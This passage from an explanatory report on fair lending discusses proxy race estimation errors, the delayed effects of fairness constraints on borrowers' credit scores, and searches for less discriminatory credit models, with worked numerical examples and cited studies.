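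The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. But relatives who share a surname often live near each other, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) describes another error, in which the estimate for a woman who takes her husband's surname reflects his race. This biases a group's average if such women are common, are often misclassified, and have different outcomes from other women in the group.

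#### Errors in measured disparities

Analysts can turn the probabilities of each borrower's race into labels, for example by counting everyone with a probability above 50 percent of being Black as Black, or they can use the probabilities as weights. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows why labels can exaggerate disparities.

In one example, 70 members of group A and 30 members of group B live in a high-income neighbourhood, while 30 from A and 70 from B live in a low-income one. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one, so it approves 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood will label everyone in the high-income one as A and everyone in the low-income one as B, and will measure a gap of 100 points.

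Weighting gives the right answer here. Each approved person counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, so the measured approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. But this works only because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike. If the lender favoured members of A over their neighbours from B, weighting would understate the gap in approval rates.

Chen and colleagues found both errors when they compared location-based estimates of race with self-reported race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50 to 90 percent increased the labels' error and left 63 percent of applicants unclassified.

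#### Errors in the measured accuracy loss

Wrong labels also mix the groups when a researcher measures accuracy. If a quarter of the people labelled B belong to A, and the constraint does not affect A, a 6.4-point loss in B will appear as 4.8 points. This assumes the correctly labelled members of B are typical of the group.

Borrowers labeled as minority in test data are often unrepresentative of the whole group. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a method for estimating race from names and locations, reports that BISG, another such method, was wrong for 15.1 percent of people in Florida voter records and often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white. The people BISG does label as minority may therefore be poorer than the group as a whole. If they are also more likely to be among the risky applicants newly approved, the measured loss could be too large.

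Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local car insurance premiums and found errors in both directions. They also proved that using estimated race can shift measured differences towards the majority's result, even when most labels are correct.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes estimating approval rates by race from surnames alone, by fitting a line that relates the approval rate to the probability that an applicant is Black. Suppose lenders approve 65 percent of applicants whose surnames imply a 20 percent chance of being Black, and 50 percent of those whose surnames imply an 80 percent chance. Extending the line to 100 percent and 0 percent gives approval rates of 45 percent for Black applicants and 70 percent for others. A researcher could estimate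 accuracy in the same way by replacing the approval rate with the share of decisions that were correct.

This method works only if surname is unrelated to the outcome within each racial group. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, it reduced the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points with BISG weights to 2.2. Part of the improvement came from adjusting the race probabilities for income.

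For some groups, the estimates of race are too inaccurate to use. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an independent review of an online lending platform, left out Native American and multiracial applicants for this reason. Where the law allows it, collecting self-reported race from a sample of applicants would show how large the errors are.

### Changes in the applicant pool after launch

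A test set that matches the lender's applicants at launch may not match them later. The lender may expand into a new region or change its advertising, and a recession can alter both who applies and who repays.

Suppose the second lender keeps its constrained model, which approves everyone in B's top four bands and 80 percent of the lowest. At launch, the lowest band contains 200 of every 1,000 applicants in B. A year later it contains 400, and each of the other bands contains 150. The lender now approves 320 people from the lowest band instead of 160, and the accuracy loss in B doubles from 6.4 to 12.8 points. But B's approval rate falls from 96 to 92 percent, so a lender that monitors approval gaps would see little change.

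Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the approval gap exceeds 0.11 (a limit of 0.1 plus a small allowance) and raises an alert once the total passes 0.1. In the simulation, a gradual shift moved the gap in each of the 21 constrained models 60 percent of the way back to its original level. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because the constraint had never brought them within the limit. It flagged five more during the shift and never flagged the other seven. Narla chose the size of the shift, so these results show how the monitor works but not how often fairness deteriorates in practice.

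The monitor would not raise an alert for the second lender, where the gap reaches only 0.04. Measuring accuracy directly takes much longer, because the lender has to wait for the new borrowers to repay or default. In the meantime, the lender could track the distribution of scores among minority applicants, which would show the growth in the lowest band as soon as those people applied.

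## What wrong approvals and refusals do to borrowers

A false approval and a false refusal each count as one error when accuracy is measured, but they affect borrowers differently. A borrower who defaults has a debt they cannot pay and a mark on their credit file that other lenders will see. If the loan was a mortgage or car loan, the lender can also take the home or car. A creditworthy applicant who is turned down loses a chance to build a repayment record, and may go without the purchase or borrow from a more expensive lender. A refusal can also lower a credit score, though Liu and colleagues note that the effect is small compared with that of a default.

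The break-even formula for lenders works for borrowers too. If repaying a loan leaves a borrower better off by G than being refused, and defaulting leaves them worse off by D, approval helps on average when the chance of repaying is above D / (D + G). Whether a fairness constraint helps a group therefore depends on D and G, which vary a lot between kinds of loan.

### Evidence from approval cutoffs

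Comparing approved applicants with refused ones is a poor way to measure a loan's effect, because the approved applicants were usually better off to begin with. Economists get a fairer comparison from a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a lender's score cutoff. The two groups are nearly alike, but those above the cutoff are much more likely to get a loan, so later differences between them probably come from the loan.

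For business loans, approval seems to bring large gains. *Credit and Income*, by Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, studied small-firm owners who applied to one bank. Five years later, approved applicants' incomes were more than 10 percent higher than they would have been after a refusal, and the effect was larger in rural and low-income areas. *How Much does Credit Matter for Small Business Success*, by Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues (2013), used data from a US lender with an automated review process. Startups that received a fairly small loan were much more likely to survive, earned more revenue and created more jobs.

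Expensive credit appears to be worse for borrowers. In *How do payday loans affect borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt matched 99 percent of the payday loans approved in Britain over two years to borrowers' credit files. The loans relieved cash shortages only briefly and led people to take on more debt.

Even a repaid loan does not always improve a credit record. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2023), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that borrowing from a high-cost British lender lowered people's credit scores and reduced their later bank credit, although it did not make them less reliable at repaying later debts. In an earlier draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2016), they reported that the lender charged over 700 percent a year on loans averaging £288. The lender assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random, and some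 officers were more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate the effect on an average applicant. Taking a loan lowered the credit score by 4.7 percent within the same quarter, before any sign of worse repayment. Applicants near the lender's cutoff already had very low scores, and the loan changed neither their scores nor their chance of default.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being (2022)* reports that digital loan borrowers' well-being rose substantially. The study found no substantial harm, but it covered a fairly short period.

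Cutoff studies provide limited evidence about fairness constraints. They average the effect of approval over people who repay and people who default, so they do not isolate the effect of false approvals. They also cover only people close to the cutoff. In the earlier worked example, the lender with a cutoff of 0.8 reaches demographic parity by approving people with only a 0.5 chance of repaying, and approval could affect them very differently.

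### Credit scores as a measure of harm

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a value for each outcome. With their values of +75 points for a repaid loan, −150 for a default and zero for a refusal, the expected change for a borrower whose chance of repaying is p is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A group's average change is the sum of these expected changes for everyone approved, divided by the number of people in the group, including those refused.

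In the worked example, group B has 1,000 applicants, with 200 in each of five bands. Approval raises an applicant's score by an average of 63.75 points in the 0.95 band, 41.25 in the 0.85 band and 7.5 in the 0.7 band. It lowers the score by an average of 37.5 points in the 0.5 band and 82.5 in the 0.3 band.

| Policy for group B | Share approved | Average score change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cutoff of 0.8 | 40% | +21 |
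| Highest average score | 60% | +22.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 74% | +17 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | +15 |
| Approve everyone | 100% | −1.5 |

Demographic parity doubles approvals in B, but the average score gain falls from 21 points to 15. Of the 400 new borrowers, 240 repay and gain a total of 18,000 points, while 160 default and lose 24,000. The average doesn't show how many more people are affected, with rising scores for 600 borrowers instead of 360 and falling scores for 200 instead of 40.

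The same constraint raised B's accuracy by 8 points, because approving a borrower improves accuracy when their chance of repaying is above one in two, but raises the average score only when it is above two in three. Parity does more damage when the lender with a cutoff of 0.5 imposes it, because all that lender's new borrowers come from the 0.3 band. B's average gain then falls from 15 points to 1.8.

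### When a constraint helps, stalls or harms

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against its approval rate, and call the result the outcome curve. If the lender approves people in order of score, the curve rises to a peak and then falls. A policy causes relative harm if the group does worse than under the baseline, and active harm if its average score falls. If the average does not change, the group stagnates. For group B, relative harm begins when the lender approves more than 64 percent of the group, and active harm begins at about 98 percent.

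The main results of "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" assume that the lender is more cautious than borrowers need it to be. This holds, for example, if the lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains from a repaid loan, while a borrower's credit score falls only twice as much after a default as it rises after repayment. Without a fairness constraint, such a lender never lowers a group's average score, and its approval rate is at or below the one that would raise that average most. A modest increase in approvals can then help the group, but a large one can go past that rate.

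Whether a fairness constraint helps or harms a disadvantaged group depends partly on the group's size. Demographic parity raises a small group's approval rate to about the rate the other group had before the constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that if lending to the disadvantaged group at that rate would lower its average score, parity causes active harm whenever the group is small enough. A similar result holds for equal opportunity, with true positive rates in place of approval rates. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each constraint improves the group's outcome for some range of group sizes.

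Equal opportunity can also harm a group by reducing its approvals. Suppose that in one group 40 percent of applicants have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.05 chance. In an equally large second group, 60 percent have a 0.9 chance and the rest have a 0.7 chance. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 approves 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, but it approves 93 percent of the first group's repayers and only 66 percent of the second's. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cheapest way to equalize approval rates among repayers is to refuse good applicants in the first group, which already had fewer approvals, and demographic parity would never do this.

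Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for borrowers. When the two groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, equal opportunity tends to be more cautious and can avoid active harm in cases where demographic parity causes it.

Scoring errors can strengthen the case for a fairness constraint. If a lender systematically underestimates one group's chance of repaying, it approves too few of that group's members, and extra approvals are more likely to help. This argument applies only when scores are too low across the group, so random noise, which is much of the problem with thin credit files, would not be enough.

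#### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 US scores, for a population that was 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. Demographic parity caused active harm when the lender's loss-to-gain ratio was four to one, but not when it was ten to one. Equal opportunity caused no active harm at either ratio, and at four to one it raised Black borrowers' average score about as much as the baseline did.

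One proposal is for the lender to drop the fairness constraint and maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the worked example, the lender with a cutoff of 0.8 would approve B's top three bands. That gives the highest possible average gain, 22.5 points, and costs 100 in profit, compared with 400 for raising B to parity. But this works only if the lender can predict how loans will affect borrowers.

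### Tests with trained models

Liu and colleagues moved cutoffs directly, while Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether the same harm appears when standard software trains a model under a fairness constraint. They trained four kinds of model on their 100,000 simulated applicants: a decision tree, logistic regression, gradient boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) and naive Bayes (a simple probability model).

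They imposed five constraints: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates, and equal overall error rates (the same accuracy in each group).

Without a constraint, three of the models were about 88 percent accurate, and the constraints lowered this by about 1 to 4 points. Naive Bayes started at 85.7 percent and became slightly more accurate under two of the constraints. For Black applicants, every constraint except equal error rates changed the distribution of credit scores by a statistically significant amount in all four models. Most constrained models left Black applicants worse off than the baseline did, and demographic parity was the worst for them in every kind of model.

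The 2023 paper shows these score changes only as charts, but an earlier workshop paper on the same data gives figures. In it, Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, report these results for the decision tree:

| Constraint | Overall accuracy | Average score change, Black applicants | Average score change, white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
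| None | 88.3% | +6.3 | +39.3 |
| Equal error rates | 85.4% | +6.3 | +36.9 |
| Equalized odds | 85.6% | −4.2 | +38.2 |
| Equal false positive rates | 87.8% | −4.5 | +39.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 87.0% | −14.1 | +39.6 |
| Demographic parity | 85.1% | −38.4 | +39.5 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to harm here. The equal opportunity constraint lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but turned a gain for Black applicants into a clear loss. Requiring equal error rates lowered accuracy about twice as much and left Black applicants' average unchanged. That constraint probably worked by levelling down, since accuracy fell and only white applicants' scores got worse.

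Under demographic parity, the decision tree approved about 78 percent of applicants. If 34 percent of Black applicants would repay, as in the 2023 paper, at least 56 percent of the Black borrowers it approved would default.

Equal opportunity caused active harm in these experiments but not in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. The baseline cutoff probably explains much of the difference. Standard software approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 0.5, so most of the applicants a constraint adds will lose at least 37.5 points each on average. The lenders Liu and colleagues had in mind are more cautious and would refuse anyone with less than a two in three chance of repaying.

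#### Different score changes

Jorgensen and colleagues then varied the assumed score changes for the decision tree, drawing each borrower's gain or loss at random around a chosen average. With an average gain of 75 points and an average loss of 150, the results matched those above. With both averages at 100, only demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score, but equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates still left them worse off than the baseline did. With an average gain of 150 and an average loss of 75, the constraints differed much less, though demographic parity remained the worst.

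These results fit the break-even formula. If the gain from repaying equals the loss from defaulting, a loan helps borrowers on average only when their chance of repaying is above 0.5. The software's cutoff is also 0.5, so further approvals still do harm. If the gain is 150 and the loss is 75, the break-even point is one third, so some of the extra approvals help.

#### Different populations and test sets

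A lender might try to avoid the harm by training on more balanced data. Jorgensen and colleagues generated eight more datasets in which Black applicants made up 12, 50 or 88 percent of the total and 34, 50 or 66 percent of them would repay. They tested each model both on data with the same make-up as its training data and on data with the original make-up.

When the test data had the same make-up as the altered training data, Black applicants' outcomes improved as more of them repaid. These gains largely disappeared when the test data kept its original make-up. They had come mostly from testing on a population with more repayers, and retraining a model does not make real applicants more likely to repay.

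Raising the group's share of the training data reduced the harm from four of the constraints, even on the original test data, but the improvement stopped once the results were about as good as the baseline's.

### How much the findings depend on their assumptions

#### Refusal costs nothing

Assuming that refusal leaves a credit score unchanged can make a very restrictive model look harmless. In the workshop paper, Black applicants' scores changed by an average of exactly zero under the unconstrained naive Bayes model. That model's approval rates in the 2023 experiments differed by 83 percentage points between the groups, so it was refusing almost every Black applicant. Measured by average score change, it was still better for them than most of the constrained models.

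A small penalty for refusal can reverse the result in the worked example. If each refusal counts as a loss of 15 points, group B does equally well under the baseline and demographic parity. If it counts as a loss of 50 points, B's average change is −9 under the baseline and +5 under parity. Few lenders' refusals would lower a credit score by 50 points, but an applicant can also lose income or a business because of a refusal, and a credit score does not record those losses.

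Valdrighi and colleagues included a refusal penalty of 50 points in a simulation with the 2003 data. Their lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. They then let applicants return with their new scores and measured the lender's losses again. With the usual score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default, the lender's later losses were smallest when it lowered the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. Some of the extra borrowers repaid, and their higher scores made them safer customers the next time.

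That benefit disappeared when the lender also raised the cutoff for white applicants to narrow the gap. White applicants were the majority, and the losses from refusing more of them outweighed the gains. The first result also holds only if repaying a loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next one. In the model, borrowers whose scores rise always become as likely to repay as people who already had the higher score, which may be too optimistic.

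#### Default on any account

The 2003 data include defaults on any account, but the simulations treat every default as a result of the new loan. Someone who falls behind on an old credit card loses credit score points whether or not the new lender approves their loan.

The expected change in a borrower's credit score could depend heavily on which default rate the simulations use. At a score of 620, Hardt and colleagues put the chance of avoiding default on every account at 82 percent, which gives an expected change of +34.5 points. Their 2 percent chance of default on a single new loan gives +70.5 points. The simulations may therefore overstate the harm from extra approvals, though a new loan can also cause someone to miss payments on older debts.

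#### One score and one step

A model that uses only credit score and race can do little more than apply a different cutoff to each group. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave larger sets of features to future work. A model with more information might identify reliable borrowers among people with low scores, which would make extra approvals less harmful. But if it could not use race directly, it might approve applicants who are less likely to repay than others in their group, as can happen under group-blind constraints.

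The experiments also cover only one round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making (2019)* follows groups over many rounds, using credit scores and default rates by race. In its simulations, equal opportunity improved outcomes for both groups, while demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. The model assumes that the distribution of scores has the same shape in every group. The best policy depends on where the groups start.

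## When disparities can be reduced without losing accuracy

The worked examples so far assumed that the lender's model correctly estimated everyone's chance of repaying. Such a lender cannot change its most profitable decisions without giving up some profit. Real models are less accurate, and some changes that would improve them also narrow the gap between groups.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates how well a model must perform before a trade-off between accuracy and disparity becomes unavoidable. Suppose the first lender in the earlier example knew in advance who would repay. It would approve 842 of the 1,000 applicants in A and 660 of the 1,000 in B. If it then equalized approval rates by refusing 182 creditworthy people in A, its decisions would still be correct for about 91 percent of all applicants. Its baseline model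 is correct for about 74 percent. Different repayment rates therefore do not force a trade-off on a lender whose accuracy is well below 91 percent.

No lender has that foresight, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a usable model may not reach every theoretically possible combination of accuracy and equality. In the example, no usable model could do better than the baseline, because the baseline's probabilities already use all the available information. The practical question is how much room for improvement a real lender has.

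### Many models with similar accuracy

Developers can usually build many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models each misjudge 20 of the same 100 applicants, but share only 10 of those errors. The models then disagree about 20 people. If the second model approves more of the minority applicants among those 20, switching to it can narrow the gap in approval rates without reducing accuracy.

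Similarly accurate models can produce different disparities because of ordinary choices about inputs, past loans used for training, model type and random starting values. More complex models often vary more, because small changes in training can alter their predictions for more people. Developers usually choose the most accurate candidate, even if its lead is too small to matter. Black and colleagues argue that developers who do this may accept a disparity for no benefit.

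*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory alternative is available "in nearly all cases" because of multiplicity, the existence of different models that are about equally accurate. It also concludes that businesses should have a duty to look for such alternatives.

### How a lender searches

A search typically involves these steps:

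1. Choose a measure of disparity and a minimum standard of performance, such as the baseline model's AUC minus a small tolerance.
2. Set aside two batches of past loans, one for comparing models and one for a final check.
3. Train many candidates on the remaining loans, varying the inputs, the sample of loans, the type of model and settings such as the depth of decision trees. The lender can also penalize disparity during training and try different sizes of penalty.
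4. Test the candidates on the first batch and discard any that perform below the minimum.
5. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest disparity, and test it on the second batch.

In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1 to 2 percent of the best. Methods varied widely between companies.

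If minority applicants make up 10 percent of the total, a 1-point tolerance for lost overall accuracy can allow a 10-point loss among them. A lender can guard against this by setting a minimum accuracy for each group in the first step.

#### Retraining the same model

The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to repeat the same training procedure with different random choices. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested this on data about income, employment and New York mortgages, comparing white people with everyone else. For each dataset and type of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample.

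The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore reduced overall accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where this choice could reduce accuracy by about 5 percent. Hays and colleagues did not report accuracy by group. They also expect less variation at real lenders, which train on far more records.

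They developed a rule for deciding when to stop. The expected benefit of training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models (with t greater than 1), the chance is at most:

1 − [(t − 1) / α + 1]^(−1 / (t − 1))

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong, and the improvement cannot be larger than the current gap. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 points and α is 0.05, the expected reduction from the next model is at most 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. These limits are cautious, and in the experiments the actual benefit fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models.

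#### Searching every linear model

Retraining can fail to find a fairer model without showing that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. Their software solves this problem:

- Minimize the difference between groups in the share of repayers refused.
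- Keep the overall share of repayers refused no higher than under the baseline model.
- Keep the overall share of defaulters approved no higher than under the baseline model.

The last two conditions protect the lender's profit better than a limit on total errors, because they stop the search from replacing false refusals with false approvals, which cost the lender more. If the software finishes, it returns the fairest linear model for those records or proves that no linear model meets the conditions.

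Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on two credit datasets and one income dataset and found a fairer model in every audit. The improvement held up on separate test records in 15 of them. In the audits of random forests, they allowed each error rate to rise by half a percentage point.

One audit searched for a way to reduce the gap in false refusal rates between applicants with thin credit files and everyone else. The gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Across all applicants, the share of repayers refused also fell, from 52.3 to 50.9 percent, and the share of defaulters approved fell from 9.6 to 8.6 percent. When the audit data contained 10 percent fewer repayers, to simulate a change in the market, the search could reduce the gap only to 9.5 points.

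The overall rate of false refusals and the gap between groups both went down, so false refusals fell in the group that began with more of them. These figures do not show what happened to false approvals in that group. Suppose 10 percent of defaulters had thin files. A model could approve 30 percent of those defaulters instead of 10 percent and still meet the overall limit by approving fewer of the others. Accuracy for borrowers with thin files could then fall.

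#### Comparing types of model

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose a less demanding search for organizations with few resources. They recommend comparing different types of model early in development, which they call a horizontal search, whereas a vertical search adjusts the settings within one type. They applied the approach to US mortgage records from 2021, weighing each model's effect on access to credit against its harm to minority borrowers. They also tested the effect of including race as an input.

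Distribution matching trains a model to produce similar ranges of predictions for different groups. In earlier mortgage results, it reportedly reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent "without compromising system accuracy". That claim is about overall accuracy, so predictions could still have become less accurate for either group.

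### Why a fairer model can fail on new applicants

A model can look better on past records because it fits them too closely. In a deliberately absurd example from Laufer and colleagues, a lender has one set of records with repayment outcomes and a later set of applications without them. A rule that approves only those who repaid in the first set and everyone in the second is perfectly accurate on the first and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. They conclude that measurements on existing data cannot settle whether an alternative model is better. A lender or court also has to judge how the model is likely to perform in the future, and simpler models are usually less likely to overfit.

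Gillis and colleagues' audits of German Credit may contain a milder case. In the audit data, their baseline logistic regression refused 36 percent of the borrowers who repaid, while the alternative refused none of them and approved slightly fewer who defaulted. The audit data contained only about 200 people and the model had 56 inputs, so much of that improvement probably came from fitting those people.

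Choosing among many models creates a similar problem even if no single model overfits. Suppose 100 models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and sampling error typically moves each measurement by 2 points, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points. A lender that chooses the model with that measurement will still have a gap of 10 points among new applicants. The final check in the search is meant to catch this, but it works only if the lender does not repeatedly use the same records to choose a model.

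Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement remains on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model on income data and on German Credit, then repeatedly drew 100 versions and chose the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. On new income records, this reduced the gap by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and search method. The random forests also became slightly more useful to the decision-maker, while logistic regression became less useful. These usefulness scores again covered everyone together. On German Credit, which is much smaller and began with little disparity, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

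The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new records in 30 to 73 percent of searches on the income data and in fewer than 2 percent on German Credit. A lender can therefore search in good faith and still reject a model that later turns out to be fairer.

Finding the fairest possible model can also take an impractical amount of computing. Laufer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But they proved that, with full information about the population, a lender can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. This difficulty is therefore a weak reason not to look for a fairer model.

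### Better data for thin files

For applicants with thin credit files, bank cash-flow records might supply information that existing models lack, by showing regular income, rent payments and how often an account runs out of money. A lender cannot get this information by choosing among models that all lack it.

In the earlier example, the first lender refuses the 200 people in B who have a 0.5 chance of repaying. Suppose their bank records show that 100 of them have a 0.9 chance and the other 100 have a 0.1 chance. The lender can now profitably approve the first 100, of whom 90 repay. Accuracy in B rises from 66 to 74 percent, and profit on B rises from 200 to 250. Demographic parity produced the same accuracy, but with 200 false approvals instead of 50 and a loss of 200. If the records separate applicants in A equally well, A's approval rate rises by 3 points and B's by 10, so the gap narrows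 from 40 to 33 points.

Bank records could also show that some people with good credit scores are risky, which would reduce approvals. Blattner and Nelson allowed for this when they simulated more precise scores, and still found fewer mistaken approvals and fewer mistaken denials among minority applicants. However, bank records may remove less noise than the simulation did.

FinRegLab expects newer data sources, combined with machine learning, to help lenders assess people whom traditional credit data describe poorly, who are disproportionately Black, Hispanic and lower-income. Lenders testing these data should compare both kinds of error among thin-file minority applicants with and without the new data, because overall AUC could improve entirely through better predictions for people who already had long credit histories.

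### Separate cutoffs by neighbourhood income

Meursault and colleagues combined a better model with a lower cutoff for people in poorer areas. They classed a neighbourhood as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80 percent of the figure for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state outside metropolitan areas. A single model scored everyone, predicting whether people not already in default would go two years without falling 90 days behind on any account. The researchers trained it on two years of records at a time and tested it on later records.

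In one study, a hypothetical lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. It first set the single cutoff that maximized profit. It then kept that cutoff for better-off areas and lowered it for poorer areas until creditworthy people in both were equally likely to qualify. In the data used to set the most recent cutoffs, this raised the share of creditworthy people in poorer areas who qualified from 85 to about 91 percent.

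The study reports results within the poorer areas on later records, using XGBoost:

| Per 100 residents of poorer areas | Single cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| False approvals | 2.3 | 4.1 |

Accuracy for these residents rose by 7.8 percentage points, because 9.6 more people per 100 correctly qualified and 1.8 more qualified but defaulted. About 16 percent of those who newly qualified defaulted, compared with about 4 percent of those who qualified before. Meursault and colleagues count these additional defaulters as losers from the policy.

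Closing the gap with XGBoost cost the lender about 0.6 percent of its profit. But XGBoost with separate cutoffs still earned about half a percent more than logistic regression with a single cutoff, and the gap fell from 7 points to zero. A lender using logistic regression with a single cutoff could therefore increase its profit and close the gap by making both changes together. A lender already using XGBoost with a single cutoff would lose profit by switching to separate cutoffs.

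The profit figures should be read with some caution because, at the assumed loss of four to one, the changes in the table imply a small gain on residents of poorer areas, which does not fit the reported overall loss. The study also used people's repayment of other debts as a proxy for how they would repay a new loan. It grouped people by where they lived, so it does not show how accuracy changed for Black or Hispanic borrowers.

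### Biased repayment records

A fairness constraint can make a model more accurate if the training records are biased against one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studied records that omit some of a disadvantaged group's successes or wrongly label them as failures. A model trained on such records underestimates that group's chance of success.

Suppose group B has 100 applicants with strong applications, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 with weak applications, 20 of whom would repay. The records wrongly show half of B's repayers in each category as defaulters, so only 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones appear to have repaid. An ordinary model would reject everyone in B, because most people in both categories appear to default.

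Group A has the same true repayment pattern as group B, and its records are accurate. Under equal opportunity, a model that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, which would produce many errors when checked against A's records. Approving the strong applicants in both groups satisfies the constraint with fewer recorded errors overall, as long as B makes up less than three quarters of the applicants.

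| Group B | Ordinary model, refuses everyone | Constrained model, approves strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 75% | 65% |
| True accuracy | 50% | 80% |

A researcher using the biased records would report a 10-point loss for B, when accuracy had actually risen by 30 points.

For this kind of mislabelling, Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the most accurate model when:

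(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is B's share of applicants, η is the error rate of the best possible model, and ν is the share of B's repayers whom the records mislabel. In the example, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5. The condition is easier to meet when B is small, because the accurate records for A then have more influence.

Equalized odds also works when some of B's repayers are missing from the records, but it fails when they are recorded as defaulters, because correct approvals in B then look like false approvals. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so it can fail even when the best model makes no errors. If half of each group would repay but half of B's repayers are missing from the records, a perfect model would approve 50 percent of A's records and only a third of B's.

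The proof also requires the best possible model to approve the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in each, so the groups must truly repay at equal rates. The omissions and mislabelling must be unrelated to an application's strength, and there must be enough data to make sampling error negligible. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of applicants, provided the most accurate model is already fair and meets a robustness condition.

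Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can improve true accuracy for the disadvantaged group under certain assumptions, but they do not test this on borrowers, and lending data often break those assumptions. Lenders usually refuse applicants with low scores, so the people missing from their records who would have repaid are not a random sample of everyone who would repay. Groups may also repay at different rates because their incomes or savings differ, and a constraint that treated the whole difference as a recording error would lead lenders to approve more people who would not repay. Before relying on the result, a lender would need independent evidence that its records were wrong, such as repayment data from lenders that do not report to the credit bureaus.

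## Whether the trade-off can be justified

Better data or a wider search for models can sometimes narrow the gap between groups without harming anyone. When they can't, the lender must decide whether it is morally justified to make more mistakes about members of a disadvantaged group in order to approve more of them or narrow the gap.

### Three cases

The answer depends on who gains and who loses. The two lenders in the earlier worked example can illustrate three different situations.

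- Extra lending: the second lender raises approvals in the disadvantaged group, B, from 80 to 96 percent. More people in B get loans, but most of the new borrowers default.
- Reshuffling: the first lender approves as many people in B as before, but a constraint on a group-blind model leads it to refuse 100 people with a 0.85 chance of repaying and approve 100 with a 0.7 chance.
- Levelling down: the first lender cuts approvals in the better-off group, A, from 80 to 40 percent to match B.

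| Per 1,000 applicants | Group affected | Repaid loans | Defaults | Accuracy in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lending | B | +48 | +112 | −6.4 points |
| Reshuffling | B | −15 | +15 | −3 points |
| Levelling down | A | −350 | −50 | −30 points |

Extra lending is the hardest of the three cases to judge, because 48 people in B get loans that they repay. In the other two, B as a whole gains nothing.

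### Total welfare

A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses. Extra lending changes borrowers' total welfare by 48G − 112D, where G is again a borrower's gain from repaying a loan and D is the loss from defaulting. The change is positive only if a repaid loan does more than 2.3 times as much good as a default does harm. That could be true of a loan that keeps a small business open, but it is much less likely for a mortgage, where a borrower who defaults can lose their home.

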